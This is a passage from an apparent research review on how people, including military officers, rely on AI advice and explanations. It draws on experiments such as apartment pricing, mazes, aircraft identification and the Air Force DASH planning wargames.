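In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people do better when they can see the model itself instead of an account of it. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which added a fixed sum for each bathroom and each square foot, and others saw only its prediction. Both groups saw the same predictions, so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

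People who saw a formula with only two factors were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped them.

The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula had everything they needed to find the mistake, but they corrected the prediction less than people who could not. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from how odd the apartment was.

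In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the harm from showing the formula disappeared. It also essentially disappeared in the fourth experiment, when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. A warning from a planning program that "this river is wider than any in training" might therefore help a staff more than a display of the program's internal weights.

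The third experiment also measured how far people moved toward the advice. The weight of advice is

|u₂ − u₁| ÷ |m − u₁|

where u₁ is a person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the person's final estimate. If a commander expects 20 percent casualties, the program predicts 12 percent and the commander settles on 16 percent, the weight is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. This separates relying on the advice from having agreed with it all along. The weight was about the same whether people saw the simple formula or a more complex model with its workings hidden. It was also about the same when the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a human expert.

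### Deciding before seeing the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested ways to make people think before accepting advice. The researchers analyzed data from 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

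| Help from the AI | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Deciding first, waiting or clicking | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion and explanation at once found the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for people with no AI. The experiment does not show how much of this difference came from the explanation, because everyone who got a suggestion could also see an explanation.

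The delays recovered less than half of the loss and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The averages imply that people who had to decide first, wait or click did somewhat worse when the AI was right. The three methods did not differ significantly from one another, so the result does not show that deciding first works better than the other two. People also tended to do best when the AI was wrong if they were using the designs they liked and trusted least. A headquarters that chose its software based on officers' preferences could therefore pick a version that made them worse at catching errors.

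To decide first, a staff would sketch its own courses of action before opening the machine-generated ones, a step much like the written predictions in the DARPA program's after-action reviews. This would take more time, and would probably help most where officers can recognize a bad plan unaided.

### Reasons with nothing in them

People sometimes respond to the form of a reason more than its content. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, describe a classic experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. For a small job, 60 percent agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94 percent when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 percent when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

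Eiband and colleagues looked for the same effect with a diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. None of the ten people who got no explanation chose it. Four of the ten who got an empty explanation did, as did four of the ten who got a real one.

These groups are small enough that the difference could be due to chance. Unlike the version without explanations, the "empty" explanation also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, and some people may have chosen the salad for that reason. The content of the explanation also seems to have affected trust a little. On a five-point scale, the typical person rated their trust in the algorithm at 3 with no explanation, 4 with an empty one and 5 with a real one.

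The study is most useful for designing experiments. A trial that compares explained plans only with unexplained ones cannot separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of having some text on the screen. A third group should see the plan with text that contains no information about it.

Explanations do not always increase trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which people trusted a reliable system less when it gave full explanations than when it gave none. The system was a BDI agent, which chooses actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The researchers suspect that the full explanations were too long or complex. Shorter explanations, which compared the agent's choice with an alternative, led to higher trust. The full explanations could have led people to reject good advice.

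### Agreement and explanation in medical triage

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of triage decisions, run for DARPA's In the Moment program with 263 civilians who had no medical training. Participants made choices in written scenarios, then rated their trust in an artificial decision-maker that had made either the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. One group saw its explanations, another could open them with a button, and a third got none.

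People trusted the AI more when it had made the same choice as they had, with 1.87 times the odds of a higher trust rating (p = 0.02). Explanations had a weaker effect. People who got no explanations had 0.64 times the odds of a higher rating compared with people who could open explanations with a button, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.10). Showing the explanations without the button made almost no difference.

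Smith and colleagues write that explanations worked best on people who already agreed with the AI, but their statistics do not support this. The effect of explanations did not differ significantly between people who agreed and people who disagreed (p = 0.89 and 0.36 for the two comparisons). The estimated effect was larger among people who disagreed. Having no explanation cut their odds of giving a higher rating to 0.64, compared with about 0.90 for people who agreed.

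The pilot measured trust, not decision quality, so it does not show whether explanations helped anyone choose well. It does suggest that a commander's first reaction to a plan may depend more on whether it matches their own plan than on the reasons given for it.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) think people don't inevitably follow explained advice, because they weigh the effort of checking it against the risk of being wrong. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will skip both and accept the answer. An explanation that makes checking much easier should therefore reduce overreliance.

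Researchers gave 731 people a set of mazes to test whether explanations help them judge an AI's advice. Each maze had four exits, and a simulated AI picked the correct one 80 percent of the time. Some people saw only the AI's choice, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but in the largest, a grid 50 squares wide, it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. Solving such a maze takes a long time, but checking whether a colored line crosses a wall is fairly quick. When the AI described the same route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted its mistakes about as often as they did with no explanation.

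In a small extra test, the researchers used blue for the part of the route after the wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. A commander has far more at stake and so might check more carefully, but may also have much less time.

Every mistake was visible in the maze explanations, but a planning program's explanation might give the commander no visible sign of a false assumption about the simulated enemy.

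In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) propose a general theory that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They list 29 results from earlier studies and mark for each whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Could people use the explanation to check the answer? | Results | Together better than either alone? |
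|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | Yes in all 5 |
| No | 24 | No in 21, unclear in 3 |

In the three unclear cases, people also beat the AI when they saw no explanations. The five successes include the mazes and the trivia questions where the AI showed a passage supporting its answer. In most of the failures, the explanations showed how much each input had influenced the AI, as SHAP does. An officer can't judge whether a route will work just from learning that the ridge counted heavily against it.

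The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, and they already had a theory about the answer. The tasks also differed in other ways. Mazes and trivia have definite answers that anyone can recognize. Several of the tasks where explanations failed to help involved predicting crimes or incomes, which remain uncertain even with a perfect explanation. Fok and Weld accept this and argue that most tasks do not allow easy checking, whatever the method of explanation.

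They also consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. If a highlighted route leads out of the maze, the exit is correct even if the AI guessed it. They say faithful explanations may still help engineers find faults or predict whether a system will cope with new situations. A headquarters needs both kinds of help because it has to decide on tonight's plan and whether to keep using the program.

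Some parts of a military plan, like the maze, are easier to check than to work out. An officer can check whether a column leaving at dusk will reach the river by dawn, or whether the guns have enough shells for the time they must fire. Checking the timetable might take an hour even if the plan itself might take days to find. An explanation that listed these claims in order would be useful even if the network did not reason that way.

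The staff cannot check other parts of a plan this way. It cannot verify that the enemy will stay on the ridge or that a workable plan is the best one. A maze has only one correct exit, so a route that reaches it must be right, whereas both roads to the river might work. Verification can therefore protect a commander from an impossible plan better than from an inferior one.

### Explanations written by language models

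Experiments from 2026 on explanations written by language models have produced conflicting results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI's predictions more when a language model explained them, but their average accuracy did not clearly improve. People who saw only the prediction showed some judgment, relying on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Persuasive explanations also made decisions slower and their timing more variable, which would matter to a staff with an hour to choose a plan.

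*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a much better result on LSAT questions, where Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit. The AI's own accuracy was 60 percent.

| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 48.5% |
| AI's answer with probabilities | 47.0% |
| AI's answer with an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| AI's answer with a language model's explanation | 72.5% |

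With the language model's explanations, people agreed with 89.2 percent of the AI's right answers and found the correct answer on 47.5 percent of the questions it got wrong. Since the AI was right 60 percent of the time, people answered 72.5 percent of all questions correctly (0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5). The explanations beat every other kind of help on both measures, so they did more than persuade people to agree with the AI.

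This is evidence that a written explanation can improve judgment, though the reported statistics imply that only about 80 or 90 people took part. The explanations may have helped because people could check them. A logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare an argument with the text and find flaws in it. Even then, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. A written argument for the northern route would be harder to check because it would depend on facts about the enemy that are not on the page.

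Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, studied prose explanations that a language model had written from SHAP values for a forecast of a household's electricity use. The explanations had already scored highly for clarity and plausibility. Across 2,730 judgments on five tasks, they did not improve accuracy, and they seemed to make unreliable forecasts harder to spot when the inputs were unlike the training data. On one task, readers who already had the SHAP values and error figures were right 41.7 percent of the time without the prose and 39.2 percent with it.

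The readers in that study were language models standing in for people, so the study is weak evidence about officers. It is more relevant to a headquarters that uses one language model to review plans explained by another. A fluent explanation could make the reviewing model more likely to accept a plan even when the planning program is handling a situation unlike those it was trained on.

### Combining people with a stronger machine

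*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations did better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

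If this finding held for a headquarters with a very good planning program, officers who adjusted the program's plans would make them worse on average, as people did with the apartment model's ordinary predictions. But the average covers many kinds of task and does not isolate the effect of explanations. A small average loss in accuracy could also be worth accepting if the officers caught a few disastrous plans, because accuracy gives a disastrous error the same weight as any other.

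Fok and Weld ask whether a superhuman AI should work alone, since people provide little oversight if explanations have persuaded them to trust it blindly. An explanation that only increases acceptance leaves the commander formally in control but removes much of the benefit of having a commander. If a headquarters only wants its officers to accept the program's advice more often, it would do better to measure the program's record and tell them how often to follow it.

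### Evidence for and against the user's own plan

*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes two main ways for researchers to reduce overreliance. They can help people understand the AI and how reliable it is, or get them to consider the evidence for themselves. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes evaluative AI, a system built around the evidence.

Miller imagines two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you what you should do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. Yet most software that explains its recommendations works like Bluster. Miller thinks that making people wait for the recommendation does not change this, because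 the software still tells them what to do and then defends it.

Miller illustrates the alternative with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three likely diagnoses out of seven without picking one. The doctor selects a diagnosis and sees which features support it, such as the lesion's color and location, and which count against it, such as an irregular shape. The doctor can then do the same for the others.

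At the river, the staff might propose the southern route. The program would list the evidence for that route, which is few defenders and forest cover, and the evidence against it, which is a late arrival and a narrow track. It would then do the same for the northern route. Officers already do something close to this in a wargame, so it might fit a headquarters better than a ranked list.

To support the proposal, Miller cites a study of trainee anesthesiologists. Those who fixed on their first diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Trainees who quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Miller also cites work in which people decided faster and more accurately after using visual tools to explore their options. These findings support parts of the proposal, but neither study tested the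 whole system.

Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations might also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting a recommendation. The approach is meant for important, infrequent decisions made when there is time to explore. Miller also notes that much of the research on people ignoring explanations used members of the public with little at stake, so experts might behave differently.

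How well evaluative AI works also depends on where its evidence comes from. A language model could produce plausible points for and against any route, just as the LSAT researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer. The staff would need points they could check, such as distances and recent reports of the enemy's position.

A program that only commented on the staff's ideas would also never reveal a good plan that nobody had thought of. Miller's design allows the software to suggest options, so it could put an unfamiliar plan on the list without recommending it. The staff would then have to examine that plan as seriously as their own. They might reject it if the program rated it highly mainly because of a pattern in millions of simulated battles that no list of evidence could convey.

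## What makes military officers trust or reject machine advice?

Most experiments on machine advice tested members of the public. The few that tested military personnel suggest that these personnel defer to machines less than critics of military AI often fear. Senior officers say they trust AI more if it is precise, shares control with people and harms few civilians. Cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians of about the same age. Very few of these studies varied the explanations, and we found no experiment in which serving officers judged the same course of action with different explanations.

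### Nine features of an imaginary technology

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students include future generals and admirals. Nearly one hundred officers gave usable answers, according to Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute. The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which a researcher randomly varies the features of what is described and estimates how much each feature affects people's ratings.

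Each officer read nine scenarios about the US Army adopting a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against an enemy of similar strength. The scenarios varied where the technology operated (on the ground, in the air or in space), what it was for, how precise it was and how much control people kept. They also varied the number of civilian casualties, the number of friendly soldiers saved, the contribution to the mission, who regulated the technology and which other country used it. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

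| Feature | Comparison | Change in average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | Highest level instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Precision | Maximum instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Human control | Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| Oversight | International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Purpose | Gathering intelligence instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| Mission success | High contribution instead of medium | +0.05 |

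Civilian casualties changed trust by about one and a quarter points on the original five-point scale, and precision changed it by less than half a point. Officers trusted the technology about as much under American regulation as under international regulation. Where it operated and who else used it made no clear difference.

The effect of casualties is hard to apply to a commander choosing a plan, because the officers read about results. The commander at the river would have only the program's forecast of casualties and would have to decide whether to believe it.

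Explainability was not one of the nine features, so the survey cannot show whether an explanation would matter more than precision or not at all. It does show that officers may report moderate trust without one. Average trust was 0.59 at the lowest level of precision and 0.70 at the highest, both above the midpoint of the scale. But the scenarios did not specify that the technology couldn't explain itself, and some officers may have assumed that it could.

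*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) reports a survey that asked subject-matter experts what would make them trust an AI teammate. Their answers included meaningful explanations, knowing how developers had trained the system, and seeing it perform as they expected. They said actions that surprised or confused the human team members would harm their trust. Surprise would therefore count against even an excellent plan if no officer had thought of it. However, the experts had little experience with such systems, so they were mostly predicting their own reactions.

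Lushenko presents the war college survey as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the technology in the scenarios did jobs such as carrying out strikes and relaying communications. Lushenko expects similar attitudes at every level of war because senior officers have to connect battles, campaigns and strategy, but the survey did not test this.

Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve these technologies without trusting them. A low trust rating on a questionnaire therefore does not show that a commander would reject a machine-generated plan.

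### Aircraft in ten seconds

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured how 236 West Point cadets used advice when identifying aircraft. In the May 2025 study, cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, without reasons, from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong.

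The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022. The figures below come from the easier rounds with an algorithm, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias: switched to a wrong answer (share of all rounds counted) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
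| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Algorithm aversion: did not switch to the right answer (share of all rounds counted) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The cadets switched to a wrong answer less than half as often as the public. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, attitudes to AI, AI background, age and sex.

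The figures for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better, look much worse, but they probably overstate how often people rejected good advice. The researchers write that they selected rounds where the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions used an algorithm, so there should have been about 524 easy rounds with an algorithm. Since the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted the cadet in about 262 of them, but the researchers counted 516. They seem to have included rounds where the cadet was already right and the algorithm agreed, and keeping the same answer in those rounds is not aversion.

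The same problem would make the rates of automation bias look too low, but it probably does not explain the cadets' advantage. Wrong advice contradicts only people whose first answer was right. The cadets were better at the task, so they probably had more chances to switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

Cadets responded about equally to algorithms and human analysts, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. However, the adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right in the experiment. The cadets were relying on a claim about testing that they could not check, as a commander might rely on a vendor's assurance that a planning program has a good record.

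The researchers suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The two groups also came from different countries and took the survey three years apart.

Cadets may also be poor stand-ins for commanders. When Lushenko repeated the war college survey with nearly 500 cadets from the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, they trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept less accurate systems, especially ones that contributed most to the mission. A commander with decades of service might follow less machine advice, good or bad, than a West Point cadet would.

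### A little knowledge of AI

The 2022 survey also suggests that knowing a little about AI can make people more inclined to follow it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults and scored them on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the lowest scores had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from an algorithm. The chance rose to 25 percent as scores increased, then fell to 16 percent for people with the highest scores.

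Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. If the comparison holds, an officer who has tried a few AI tools might defer to a planning program more than one who has never used any, and a short introductory course could make officers too deferential until further training corrected it.

The evidence for this is indirect, because the study compared different people and did not train anyone. Only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so there were few experts. Changing an answer was also right whenever the algorithm corrected a mistake, so the most knowledgeable people may have ignored some good advice. In the comparison of cadets and young civilians, AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

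### Labels that made no difference

People can also ignore a machine altogether. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers in Australia to play a gunner protecting colleagues with a remotely controlled weapon. In each of 12 video clips, a stranger appeared with an object such as a rifle or a camera, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. The rules allowed shooting only at someone who had shown hostile intent. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those from object-recognition software, and others had none.

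The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether participants decided correctly, even when the labels were wrong. Dobos and colleagues think the participants relied on what they could see for themselves. The researchers had also warned participants that the labels could be inaccurate, which may have led some to disregard them.

With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The labels also described objects that participants could see for themselves. Officers cannot see on a map whether the enemy will hold a ridge, so they would find it harder to replace a planning program's advice with their own perception. Still, the result suggests that a headquarters could buy good software and its officers could go on planning as they did before.

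### Strike recommendations with more information

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to testing explanations. The study used a replica of a real system that recommends targets. Its abstract, reprinted by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes the results of a study that Shereshevsky helped conduct. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Giving them more detailed information removed this difference. The researchers call the added information an "explainable AI" feature and report that it also led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

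A reader commenting on Schneier's post describes the extra information as three points of source data. If that is right, participants saw some of the evidence for a strike, not an explanation of how the software weighed it. A planning program could similarly show the reports that place an enemy company on the ridge.

The result shows that more information can make soldiers as willing to act on software as on a human analyst, but not that they approved the right strikes. Shereshevsky also reports no evidence of automation bias. However, comparing the two sources cannot rule out undue deference to both, because someone who approved every strike from either source would show no preference for the machine. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

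Soldiers may behave differently in a real war. According to some reports, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected militants in Gaza, approved many of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, commanders made the important decision about reliance before any operator saw a recommendation.

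### The Vincennes and the Patriot

An organization's rules and training can affect how much people rely on a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) shows this by comparing two disasters involving American air-defense systems, the Navy's AEGIS and the Army's Patriot. Both systems track and identify aircraft and missiles, and both can fire without a human command. The Navy trained its sailors to question AEGIS and make the decisions themselves, while the Army let Patriot run automatically by default.

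In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The crew were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had been warned of a possible attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had struck another American warship, the USS Stark.

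Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that the crew rejected the system's output. The 2024 report they draw on says more cautiously that the crew did not seem to recognize the information. If the crew failed to take in correct information rather than rejecting it, adding a written explanation to the display might not have helped, because it would have given them even more to read under fire.

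Operators of the Patriot air defense system trusted it when it was wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the system misclassified coalition aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found a chain of human and machine failures. It faulted the system's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software.

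Training for Patriot operators had emphasized rote drills over judgment, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say that the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged operators to trust it without question. This matters for a planning program whose record is the main reason to trust it. A commander would need to know whether the earlier cases resembled the present one, as well as how many went well.

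The lesson about organizations probably applies to planning too, although neither disaster involved choosing a plan and both crews had far less time than a staff preparing a river crossing. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that making Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. If that doctrine made the program's first choice the default, even a skeptical staff might follow it, because rejecting it would take extra work and a reason to give the commander.

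### An experiment on plans

Choosing a course of action is a broader decision than identifying an aircraft or approving a strike. The cadets could check an aircraft's wing against a guide, while a commander has to weigh losses against speed and guess what an enemy will do. Someone who reasonably ignores a machine's label on a video may find a program that compares hundreds of routes much more useful.

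Researchers have already built parts of a suitable experiment. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), participants in a mission-planning task gave their own assessment before seeing the AI's, then made a final decision. Comparing the two showed how far the AI had changed their minds. But the task required no relevant experience, so the results may not apply to officers.

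An experiment with serving officers could give them the same plan with no explanation, an explanation that contains no useful information, or a real one. To measure whether the explanation helped, researchers could plant a flaw in some of the plans, such as too few shells for the attack, and count how many officers found it. Testing whether officers accept a plan that is better than their own would be harder, because the researchers would first need a way to establish that it was better.

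## What happened when operators were given machine-generated courses of action?

The US Air Force has come closest to testing machine-generated plans with the people who would use them. In a series of experiments in Las Vegas that began in April 2025, software teams built planning tools in a week or two, and serving operators used them in simulated battles. By the Air Force's own figures, the software produced many more options than people did in a fraction of the time, and in one experiment the best tool also made far fewer errors. Operators said they grew more confident as they used the tools. The published accounts do not include figures on how often operators accepted bad options or rejected good ones.

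The series is called DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Its participants are mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force divides command and control into 52 choices, and each experiment covers one. The problems are narrower than a battalion's river crossing, and operators have minutes to solve them, while a battalion staff might have a day.

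### Fast options and subtle errors

In DASH 1, operators had to decide which actions were possible, permissible and desirable in cases ranging from attacking a target to resupplying a unit. They worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that average decision time fell to a seventh and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors on par with people's. Because the software scenario came second, practice may account for some of the improvement, as it may in the CAMEL study of StarCraft players.

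DASH 2, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon to destroy a given target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the main result, which Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, gave to reporters. A staff using traditional methods made three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software made ten in about eight seconds.

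Some of the ten machine-generated courses of action would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gives the example of an infrared weapon, which finds its target by heat, proposed for a cloudy day. An operator reading a list of aircraft, weapons and targets would not notice the problem unless they thought to check the forecast. General Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks.

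The Department of War's more positive official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". This is compatible with General Claude's warning, because people make mistakes too. Matching human accuracy is reassuring only if people do well, and the account gives no human error rate. It does report that one team's recommendations were 70 percent valid and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent.

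Breaking Defense calculates from General Claude's figures that the software produced options 400 times as fast as the staff, but an operator cannot decide 400 times as fast. In DASH 1, people and software working together achieved a seven-fold gain. The tasks were different, but most of the gap is probably the time people take to read the options and choose one.

### What the 97 percent measures

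In DASH 3, held in September 2025, participants had to produce sequences of actions that would carry out a commander's intent. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, the problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base, and protecting a disabled Navy vessel. American, Canadian and British personnel took part, along with six companies and an Air Force team.

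Henley reported the results in January 2026 in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The software produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options met that standard.

The 97 percent figure is for the best of seven teams' tools, but the human figure is not for the best crew. A fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best crew, or the average tool against the average crew. Neither account gives the average or worst result for the tools, so a headquarters that bought one of the other six could have got a much weaker one.

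The judges' criteria are also unclear. Breaking Defense reports only that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Neither account names the judges, defines "viable", says whether the judges knew which plans came from software, or gives the number of plans the percentages cover.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave Breaking Defense several more caveats. The organizers had deliberately taken operators outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data beforehand. People forgot or misremembered this material at the critical moment, but the best software did not. These conditions favored the software, though a real war might well do the same.

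The winning company had also done a great deal of preparation, standardizing the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. A headquarters would need someone to do this every time the situation changed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a CSET study of how such software could help with ammunition supply and air planning, identifies access to data as the main obstacle, because much of it is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets.

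The simulation did not model weather. Instead, people told the operators about its effects, such as an airfield closing, a method the military calls white carding. The best-documented error in DASH 2 was a failure to allow for cloud, so the 97 percent figure is not evidence that the tools had learned to avoid that kind of mistake. Ohlund told Henley that the team did not observe any hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, in DASH 3, but a plan without hallucinations can still send the wrong sensor into bad weather.

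Even if the software scored perfectly, the commander would still have to judge which plan was best. "Viable and tactically valid" sounds like the feasibility and suitability tests that an Army staff applies before it compares plans, and both roads to the river could pass them. The score also covers only what the software proposed, and the accounts give no matching figure for the plans operators settled on after seeing the proposals. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

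### Three hundred options for each problem

Two of the teams in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent of those 300 were valid, 90 would be faulty, and even at 97 percent, nine would be faulty.

The table shows how long one person would need to check one team's output.

| Time spent on each option | One problem (300 options) | All 20 problems |
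|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 50 minutes | 17 hours |
| 1 minute | 5 hours | 100 hours |
| 5 minutes | 25 hours | 500 hours |

At 20 problems an hour and 300 options per problem, one operator would have to check an option every 0.6 seconds to keep pace with the software. The tools therefore ranked their options, and operators chose from the list. With three minutes per problem, an operator could spend a minute on each of the first three options and would leave the other 297 unread. The accuracy of the top few options thus matters far more than the average over all 300, but none of the accounts reports accuracy for the top few.

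Software faults tend to come in groups, which makes it more likely that the first three options in a list will all be faulty. If faults fell at random in a list that was 70 percent valid, this would happen less than 3 percent of the time (0.3³ = 0.027). But a single change would have raised one team's valid results from 70 to more than 90 percent. That change would have removed at least two-thirds of the invalid results, so most of them probably had one cause. For example, a program that ignores cloud could easily put three infrared weapons at the top of the list.

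Some mistakes are also easier to check for because they share a cause. Software can apply a written rule that removes infrared weapons on cloudy days to 6,000 options at once, and an officer can read the rule, but it would catch only the mistakes that somebody had thought of. Software could also group near-identical options, which an Army staff would count as one plan, so that the officer could spend the three minutes on a few different ideas.

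In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguishes a human in the loop, who takes part in creating the decision, from a human on the loop, who receives recommendations that the computer has already sorted and ranked, and "will then just make some final decisions". A list of 300 ranked options pushes an operator toward the second role, whatever the official policy, because the operator has no time to do anything else.

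### How operators came to trust the tools

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen arrived at DASH 3 skeptical that software could help with something as nuanced as building a course of action. Nguyen told Henley that by the end the tools had proved a solid starting point. Some of their output amounted to "about 80% solutions", and this had increased Nguyen's trust.

That sounds like fairly well-calibrated trust. Someone who has to finish the last fifth of a plan must understand the rest of it, and may find errors in the process. But a draft can also fix a person's attention on the idea it contains, an effect known as anchoring. An operator who spent ten minutes improving a plan to go north might never consider going south. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests of military AI do not adequately capture either anchoring or overreliance in hierarchical organizations under time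 pressure.

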